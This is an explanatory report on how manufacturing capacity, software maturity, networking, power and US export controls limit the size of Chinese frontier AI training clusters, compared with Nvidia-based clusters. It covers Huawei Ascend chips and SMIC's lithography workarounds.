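# What Limits Frontier AI Training Clusters under Chip Export Controls: Manufacturing Capacity, Power and Cost

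## What a frontier training cluster needs and what export controls restrict

A training cluster is a large group of specialised processors, wired together in one data centre or a few neighbouring ones, on which a developer trains an AI model. Training adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers or more) until its output fits the training data. For frontier models, meaning the most capable of their day, this can occupy more than a hundred thousand processors for months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, needs much the same hardware, so training and inference compete for it.

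American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these processors, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit what developers in China can get. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, first restricted finished chips and the machines that make them. It later added memory, contract chipmakers' services and, in November 2026, the renting of computing power abroad. How much these controls limit the size of a Chinese cluster depends on which input runs out first. American developers also face shortages, though not necessarily of the same inputs.

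### The parts of a cluster

The basic unit of a training cluster is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor package built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual standard of comparison, and Huawei's Ascend series is its main Chinese counterpart. "Chip" can mean either the whole package or a single piece of silicon inside it. The difference matters for export controls because different factories make the pieces.

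Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, describes the parts of an AI chip in an analysis of Huawei's products. The logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, does the arithmetic. Stacks of DRAM dies beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and supply it to the logic die very fast. This takes thousands of tiny wires, far more than a circuit board could carry, so the logic die and memory sit together on an interposer, usually a passive slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Because a single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, designers who want more computing power per package put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large dies with eight stacks of memory. Assembling dies and memory in this way is called advanced packaging.

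Without HBM, a chipmaker with plenty of good logic dies can't make accelerators, or at best can make slower ones with ordinary memory. HBM is also the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on production worldwide.

No single accelerator can hold or train a frontier model, so a cluster needs a network to connect many of them. Each accelerator does part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. While it waits for their results, its arithmetic units sit idle. Each accelerator also draws around 1,000 watts of electricity at full load, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

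The data centre building can take well over a year to bring into use. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to track the growth of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began there in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Another building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but showed no convincing signs of full operation until May 2026. The images do not show whether cooling, chips or something else caused the delay. By August 2026 the site had three working buildings, 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and an estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion.

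### From arithmetic to a number of chips

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The total for a run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, and it is well below 100% even under good conditions. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which H100s reached 70–75% of their peak on large matrix multiplications, the task that suits them best. A training run also includes operations that suit the chips less well and a lot of waiting for data from other chips, which lower utilisation further.

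The largest run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose it achieves 40% of that for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.42 × 10²¹ operations per chip

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.42 × 10²¹ ≈ 146,000 chips

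The 40% utilisation and the 100-day run are assumptions, and the number of chips needed depends on both. At 30% utilisation, the same run needs about 195,000 H100s. If the run can last 200 days, 73,000 are enough. A developer short of chips can therefore partly compensate by training for longer, but the model will arrive later, when competitors may have advanced. Developers everywhere have increased several of these factors at once. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips.

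The Grok 4 figure is old for this field. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026, and the items in its *Our latest work* from early November to 3 December 2026 include no newer estimate. No comparable figure is public for the closed models of 2026, because their developers don't disclose such details. Estimates for earlier closed models are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but marks the figure as speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ probable.

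Two rough estimates suggest that frontier training compute has grown considerably since Grok 4. The LessWrong post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for what is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would take 380,000 H100s under the assumptions above. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 730,000 H100s. The first figure is one person's guess and the second is an extrapolation, so neither can replace the Grok 4 estimate of 146,000 H100s. However, that estimate is best taken as the size of a cluster at the 2025 frontier, and it is probably low for the end of 2026.

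### Putting different chips on one scale

Few developers own only H100s, and Chinese developers own an especially wide mix of chips. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Epoch AI uses the speed for 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it (1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100) and for 16-bit arithmetic where it does not. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method.

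US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable whichever format their makers advertise. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at both 16-bit (989 × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 × 8) precision. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses this figure as its unit, so H100e and TPP are nearly the same measure in different units.

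They also leave out the same things. The comparison below combines specifications from Blablová and Rahman with Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's newest chips. The TPP and H100e values are calculated from these numbers.

| Accelerator | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
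| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 (16-bit) | 12,000 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 0.51 | 4.0 |

The two versions of the Ascend 950 count the same because they contain the same compute die, although one can move data in and out of memory two and a half times as fast as the other. That makes them very different products for work that depends on reading memory, such as generating a long answer word by word. The older 910C ranks above both because it does more 16-bit arithmetic. The 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers natively, which the 910C does not, but this does not raise its ranking.

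Neither measure includes the network between chips or software quality, which determine how much of its peak speed a cluster can use. As a result, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their H100e figure suggests. The January 2026 licence policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a limit on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000).

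### Which input sets the size

In an example with invented numbers, a developer wants to build the largest cluster it can. Its suppliers can deliver 60,000 accelerators this year. Its site has a 200-megawatt grid connection, enough for 100,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each, including their share of servers, network and cooling. Its investors have provided $6 billion, enough for 120,000 accelerators at a total cost of $50,000 each. The cluster will have 60,000 accelerators because supply is the lowest of the three limits.

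Chips are then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage sets the size of the cluster. A second power line would not let this developer build a larger one. Another 40,000 chips would raise the cluster to 100,000, where power would become the limit. Beyond 120,000 chips, the developer would also need more money.

Chip production is limited in the same way, because the scarcest component caps the number of accelerators that can be finished. Epoch AI argues that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits Huawei's production in 2026. It expects the weaker performance of each chip to become the bigger handicap from about 2028, as Chinese memory output grows. Outside China, electricity can be the limit instead, and accelerators stay in warehouses if the grid cannot power them.

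Real constraints interact more than those in the example. A cluster whose chips do less arithmetic per watt reaches its power limit at a lower computing capacity, and a factory that discards half its dies charges more for the rest. Developers can also spend money to loosen other limits, for instance by paying smugglers' prices for chips. The binding constraint therefore depends on the developer and the time, and it may differ between Huawei as a manufacturer and a laboratory that buys its chips.

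### Yearly output, installed stock and a single cluster

Much confusion about Chinese computing power comes from comparing three different quantities.

One measure of chip supply is a flow, the number of chips a company makes or sells in a year. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

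Another measure is the stock, meaning all the chips shipped worldwide so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put it at more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is larger than that, so the stock figure quickly becomes outdated as a guide to who leads. By another Epoch AI estimate, the stock tripled in 2025.

A model is trained on one cluster controlled by one developer, so China's total chip supply does not show how many frontier clusters it can equip. Huawei's 880,000 H100e for 2026 would be enough for six clusters of the Grok 4 class, at the 146,000 H100s each worked out above, if they all went to training. But half of Huawei's units this year are the 950PR, designed for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input, and many companies share the rest. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that China's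 Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, twenty times the Grok 4 run, but judged them probably insufficient for a leading model because dozens of developers divided the chips, inference took a substantial portion, and large Huawei clusters had a record of poor utilisation.

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the matter cited by TechNode (2026). At about 80,000 H100e, this would be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them, so a count of chips available for training should exclude them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

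Horinger, at 81,000 H100e, is about the same size. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 180 days for a run like Grok 4's, provided that buildings in two separate zones could work as one cluster and Huawei's software could sustain that utilisation. Epoch AI puts the site at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100e. This gap between the best-documented Huawei site and the top American one is a better guide to training capacity than any national total, although a developer may not use a whole site for training. Epoch AI now keeps separate estimates of chips sold, owned and used, and introduced the last of these in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

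### The layers of control

US controls mainly limit the first two terms of the formula, the number of chips and their peak speed. They affect utilisation only indirectly, by pushing developers onto hardware with less mature software, and they do not affect China's electricity supply. BIS has added the controls in layers, each meant to close a way around the others.

**Finished chips (October 2022).** On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes and amends the rule. The first version was based partly on the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with weakened models that stayed under the limits. In October 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.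 Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, so a seller cannot lower it just by slowing the connections. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Licensed sales of some Nvidia chips are an exception, and their terms have changed repeatedly.

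**Manufacturing equipment (October 2022).** The same rule restricted the machines that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves. Narrower limits on equipment already existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the list of restricted equipment in 2023 and again in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

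The December 2024 rule also extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Until then, a Chinese designer that could get logic dies made in China was free to buy HBM from South Korea.

**Foundry services (January 2025).** A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, so a Chinese firm could try to have a foreign foundry make chips that it could not buy finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging firms, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless they can overcome the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to do so, which depend on approved or authorised designers and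 approved packaging firms. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed two of the existing ways for designers with Chinese headquarters and some others.

**Remote use (November 2026).** Before BIS issued a new rule in November 2026, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this practice through the growth of chip imports in South-East Asia. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providers of computing capacity because they ship nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the new rule to 19 November. Suppliers now need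 a licence where a data centre anywhere gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s by a conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 146,000 H100s in the worked example have a TPP of 2.3 billion, more than 190 times the threshold.

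## Software and networking for clusters of weaker chips

Developers who replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones have to rewrite much of the software that their models run on, and until the new software is good, the chips sit idle much of the time. The same job also takes more chips when each one is weaker, so moving data between them becomes a larger part of the work. Both problems lower utilisation, the only term in the training formula that a developer can improve without more hardware or a longer run.

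### What a change of chip involves

Developers use a framework such as PyTorch to describe a model as a sequence of operations on large arrays of numbers. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program written for one family of chips that specifies which data to fetch, in what order, and which arithmetic units process it. A kernel for an Nvidia chip doesn't work on a Huawei chip because their instructions and on-chip memories differ. Chipmakers supply kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication, but new models tend to use new operations, which need new kernels to be written and tuned.

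A compiler translates kernels into machine instructions. It can also fuse several operations into one, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. A communication library moves results between chips and has to suit the cluster's wiring.

Number formats can force deeper changes. The Ascend 910C lacks the 950's native 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer with an 8-bit training recipe has to go back to 16 bits, which doubles the memory each number takes. Non-Chinese chips can have similar trouble. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, SemiAnalysis found that it ran immediately on Nvidia chips, mostly with the published recipes. On AMD's MI355X, the model's native mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers didn't work, so the testers had to use a converted 8-bit version.

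A long training run also has to continue after hardware fails. The training program saves its state at intervals, and after a fault the software must find the bad chip, work around it and reload the saved state. Recovery takes time even on Nvidia's mature systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, reached 21% utilisation on Nvidia B300s when running steadily, but warming up after restarts lowered the average to 18%.

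### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia's software stack is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which dates from 2018. Their components look similar. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) lists CANN's as a runtime, a kernel library, a compiler and a communication library called HCCL, the counterpart of Nvidia's NCCL. A connector called torch_npu maps PyTorch's operations onto CANN's kernels.

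The difference is in how many combinations of models and features work. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips, for serving only. This took twelve patches to the Ascend plug-in for vLLM, a widely used serving program. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed because the reference set-up never split a model into successive stages on different chips. One of them corrupted the output without causing a crash. Yu also switched off several features meant to increase speed, and needed a watchdog program to restart the service when the chips failed under sustained load. The study covers one machine with older chips and makes no controlled comparison with Nvidia's, but it is a rare detailed account from outside Huawei.

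Huawei changed the hardware in the Ascend 950 to make it easier to program. Earlier Ascends use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a whole row of numbers and the programmer must first arrange the data in rows. Epoch AI describes SIMD as efficient in silicon but hard to program and incompatible with software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 also supports SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), which CUDA relies on. With SIMT, the programmer writes code for one thread, and the hardware runs many threads together, each of which can fetch data from a different address. SIMT support takes up die area, but Huawei added it even while making the chip smaller.

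SIMT should help most when data is scattered in memory. This happens in DeepSeek V4's sparse attention, where the model looks up selected pieces of the earlier text instead of reading all of it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training V4-Pro with 910Cs, shows that this step runs poorly on a SIMD chip. The units for matrix multiplication were more than 90% busy, but in the sparse-attention kernels the vector units worked only about 9.5% of the time, and most of the rest went on moving data and computing addresses. These kernels took roughly a quarter of all computing time. SIMT gives programmers a more natural way to write them, but CUDA programs still need a compiler for Huawei's instructions, substitutes for Nvidia's libraries and new tuning.

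On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in its matrix multiplication and communication libraries and in TileLang, a language for writing kernels for chips from several makers (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). This reduces the work of supporting two kinds of chip, but it covers only part of what CUDA offers.

### Serving models and training them

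If chips run finished models well, that is only weak evidence that they can train new ones. Running a model takes only a forward pass through its layers. Training adds a backward pass that computes a correction for every parameter, and the chips must combine their corrections before the next step. An unnoticed numerical error during training can also spoil weeks of work.

Chinese chips have made clear progress in serving models. Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon all supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release, according to TrendForce (2026). Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its serving software for Ascend, on 1 December 2026 and claimed that V4.1-Flash was already handling large-scale user traffic on the 950DT. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the performance figures are DeepSeek's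 own, but outsiders with the hardware can now test the code.

DeepSeek made the best-known attempt at training on Ascend chips, with its R2 model, and Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, they still couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The model's size, the number of chips and the utilisation aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether the software, the network or the chips caused the failure.

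Huawei has had more success with its own models. To read its results, one needs the exact measure, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as follows:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ combined peak speed

Training takes about six operations per token (a short piece of text) for each parameter in use. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. The same guide suggests aiming for more than 40%.

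Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% on about 4,000. Output per chip rose roughly in proportion, from about 150 to 240 tokens per second. Part of the gain came from communication and memory management. The team had also designed the model to suit the hardware. They simulated around 10,000 possible shapes and picked one with wide layers, because Ascend chips can do a lot of arithmetic relative to their bandwidth. A laboratory using a model designed for Nvidia's chips may not do as well. Huawei applied the same methods to a smaller model in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) and reports a 35% relative increase in utilisation.

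The T-Rex project is closer to an ordinary port, because its team had to take DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro as it was. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites the Shenzhen government as saying that the cluster had at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Utilisation was 11.67% with an open-source recipe. The team raised it to 34.22% on the same type of chip by dividing the work better, improving coordination with the host processors and writing new kernels. However, this was post-training, which adapts an existing model and takes far less computing than building one. Each step updated all the parameters, so the result is useful evidence about kernels and communication, but only weak evidence about whether tens of thousands of Ascends can run together for months.

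Huawei took part in both projects, so neither figure is independent. The closest outside tests measured other things. Yu's tests covered serving, and Shan and Patel timed memory access on a single 950PR.

V4 doesn't count as a model trained on Chinese chips, despite its reputation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes V4 as optimised for Ascend rather than CUDA, but the work the article cites concerns inference. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) that the planned V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model pre-trained on Ascend, which implies that V4 was pre-trained on other hardware.

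Huawei's utilisation figures of 30% and 34% are higher than the 21% in the Beam report, but they don't show that Huawei has caught up, because utilisation is a share of peak speed and the Nvidia chip's peak is much higher. At 34.22% of its peak of 752 trillion operations per second, a 910C does about 257 trillion useful operations per second. At 21% of 2,250 trillion, a B300 does about 473 trillion, nearly twice as many. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and the ways of counting may too. The Beam run also shows that Nvidia's chips don't always reach 40% utilisation.

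### Joining thousands of chips

Huawei connects more chips to make up for each one being weaker. A scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by a cluster's fastest network, and Huawei's are much larger than Nvidia's. The link speeds below come from Epoch AI, and the last column multiplies the number of chips by the H100e values given earlier.

| System | Chips in the domain | Link speed per chip, one way (TB/s) | H100e in the domain |
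|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | 160 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 0.4 | 290 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | 4,100 |

CloudMatrix 384 spreads its chips over 16 racks connected by optical links. Its theoretical computing throughput is nearly twice that of Nvidia's single-rack system, but it uses more than five times as many chips and much more power. The SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, is far larger than either system.

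The link speeds aren't directly comparable across rows, however. NVL72 and CloudMatrix are non-blocking, meaning that all their chips can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD has levels. Sixty-four chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Each chip can send the listed 1 TB per second into this network, but data for a distant chip cross several shared links, any of which may be congested.

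During training, chips can spend more of their time calculating if they exchange data within a rack rather than between racks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the links leaving a rack of 64 chips carry 16 TB per second in total. In each step, every chip calculates for 40 milliseconds and then sends 10 GB to a partner. If the partners are in the same rack, the transfer runs at 1 TB per second and takes 10 milliseconds, so the chips calculate for 80% of the time. If all the partners are in other racks, the 64 chips share the outgoing links and get 0.25 TB per second each. The transfer then takes 40 milliseconds, and the chips calculate for only half the time.

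Software can reduce this loss by sending data while the chips calculate and, above all, by choosing well which chips do which work. Chips that hold slices of the same layer exchange data constantly, so they belong close together. Whole copies of the model can sit further apart because they combine their corrections only at the end of a step. Random placement can slow a job on an ordinary cluster of 512 GPUs by a factor of two to three, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. In *SLAI T-Rex*, communication took 52.2% of the chips' working time under the original division of work.

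*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues at Huawei and Zhejiang University, 2026) describes a training system for Huawei's clusters that uses this kind of placement. The system keeps frequent exchanges inside a supernode, Huawei's term for a scale-up domain, because links between supernodes are about ten times slower. In a test with 128 processes, each step took 25.5% less time than with Megatron, a standard training program. The system also ran a model with 505 billion parameters on 384 cards, and exchanging parameters and corrections took only 2.9% of each step. That run used no more cards than a single CloudMatrix holds.

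A frontier run needs many domains whichever company supplies them. The 146,000 H100e of the Grok 4 example would fill about 890 Nvidia racks, 500 CloudMatrix systems or 35 SuperPoDs. Bandwidth for Nvidia's chips also drops at the edge of the domain, from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second when data leave the rack. A larger domain keeps more traffic on the faster links. This especially helps mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store, and the messages between chips are small, so narrow links matter less. However, larger domains need more switches and optical modules, which can fail. It is uncertain how well the SuperPoD handles heavier traffic, because Huawei hasn't published the speed between the system's two halves or between distant pairs of chips.

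### How much better software is worth

Rearranging the training formula gives the number of chips for a run:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

For a run of Grok 4's size on Ascend 910Cs in 100 days, the results are:

| Utilisation | Ascend 910Cs needed |
|---|---|
| 11.67% (T-Rex at the start) | 659,000 |
| 30% (Pangu Ultra MoE) | 257,000 |
| 40% | 192,000 |

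Raising utilisation from 30% to 40% cuts the number of chips required by a quarter, or about 64,000. Software can provide gains of this kind. *AsyncHZP* (2025) raised utilisation from 33.83% to 40.41% on a model with 9 billion parameters by changing how the chips divide and exchange the parameters and the gradients used to update them. For a developer with a fixed number of chips, such a gain has the same effect as adding more.

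Software that raised utilisation from 30% to 40% would cut the number of chips needed by a quarter, but the shortage is much larger than that. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, equivalent to 264,000 fully used H100s at 30% utilisation and 352,000 at 40%. Nvidia's 23 million H100e are equivalent to 9.2 million at 40%, so better software would shrink Nvidia's lead from 35 times to 26 times. Even if every Huawei chip ran constantly at its peak, which no real cluster comes near, Nvidia's output would still provide ten times as much computing. If Nvidia's customers typically managed only the 21% utilisation of the Beam run, Huawei at 40% would still be about 14 times behind.

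Better software can worsen the chip shortage by increasing demand. After DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese technology companies rushed to order the Ascend 950PR. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip's price reportedly rose by about 20%, and planned production was likely to fall short of demand.

Portability is worth far more than a quarter to a laboratory whose training software doesn't work on Ascend at all, as DeepSeek's apparently didn't for R2. Such a laboratory's effective utilisation for training is zero, however many of the chips it owns. Once the port works, it can train on all of them. The national total stays the same, and chips that move to training are no longer available to serve users, but one developer's largest possible cluster could grow several times over.

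### Could Huawei and its customers catch up together?

The main counterargument to this arithmetic is that software and hardware improve each other. Much of Nvidia's software lead comes from frontier labs pushing its chips to their limits and reporting problems, which Nvidia uses to fix its software and adjust its next design. Export controls could start the same process in China by moving demanding work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI considers this a plausible route to competitive software, and adds that Chinese labs may be more willing than closed Western ones to share details of their models. But it places Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. Shan and Patel are more optimistic, calling Huawei's software ecosystem already mature and expecting DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

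A feedback loop between DeepSeek and Huawei's chip designers seems to have started. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei engineers are working in DeepSeek's offices and using its suggestions on arithmetic and data transfer in their chip designs. Huawei has also brought forward the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor*. There is less published evidence on performance. DeepSeek measured its new communication library on an experimental configuration that needed tuning by hand, and tests of single components don't show how fast a whole model trains.

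The software side of the loop can improve quickly, as T-Rex's threefold gain shows, but most of that gain came from a very low base. Raising utilization from 34% to an excellent 50% would increase performance by less than half. Hardware gains have no such ceiling, but they depend on factories that DeepSeek's advice can't improve. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960, which would roughly match an H100's specifications, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027, measured in 4-bit arithmetic. The loop could plausibly make Ascend chips good enough to train competitive models sooner than expected from their specifications, but it is much less likely to close a gap of that size.

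DeepSeek's V5 should provide better evidence than anything so far. Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say the company plans to train it on Ascend chips. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly aims to train it on the Ascend 950 in 2027. Earlier reports said the 160,000 950DTs DeepSeek planned to have in Inner Mongolia were reserved for inference, so either that plan has changed or V5 will need other chips.

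## Making processor dies without the newest lithography machines

Better software helps only if Huawei can get enough chips made. Huawei designs its own processor dies but relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. SMIC can't buy the machines that TSMC uses to print its densest chips, so it makes usable processors with older machines, which takes more steps and produces fewer working dies.

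### From wafer to die

A chip factory, or fab, builds transistors and then wiring in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, one small field at a time. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and etching cuts the pattern into the material below. After dozens of layers, which usually take a few months, the fab tests the dies and cuts them from the wafer.

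How fine a pattern the machine can print in one exposure depends mostly on the wavelength of its light:

smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ depends on the fab's process and is lower when the fab prints finer lines with the same optics, with a practical minimum of about 0.28. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their smallest pitch is therefore about 80 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and reach about 26 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k₁ of 0.32.

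Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it can't sell them to China. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that in 2018 Washington pressed the Netherlands to block such sales.

### Printing one layer in several steps

The tightest wires in SMIC's best process have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, far below what a DUV machine can print in a single exposure. SMIC reaches this pitch by multiplying the lines after printing them. The machine first prints lines at twice the desired pitch. The fab then covers them with a thin film, etches the film away except on the side walls of each line, and removes the lines. Two walls remain for every printed line, which halves the pitch. Repeating the procedure on the walls reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original.

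Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process, and found evidence of both methods. The fins that form its transistors are about 32 nanometres apart, which is consistent with quadruple patterning, where a pattern printed at 128 nanometres is divided by four. The lowest layer of wires also needed quadruple patterning, while the next two, at 38 and 40 nanometres, needed only double. TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only double patterning for its lowest wires. SMIC also saved area through layout, for instance by placing electrical contacts directly above the active part of the transistor.

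SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, although TSMC uses some EUV for N6. But N6 is several generations old, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's N3P, which fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. A Huawei die therefore has room for about half as many transistors as an Nvidia die of the same size. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

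SMIC can still improve without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors by using quadruple patterning on more layers, and that a later N+5 could reach 164 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Both figures are for plausible designs rather than measured chips. Each step would cost more and leave less room for error than the last.

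Density also overstates how close SMIC has come to TSMC. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Huawei's core design accounts for part of this difference, but TSMC's newer processes also let a chip reach the same speed at a lower voltage.

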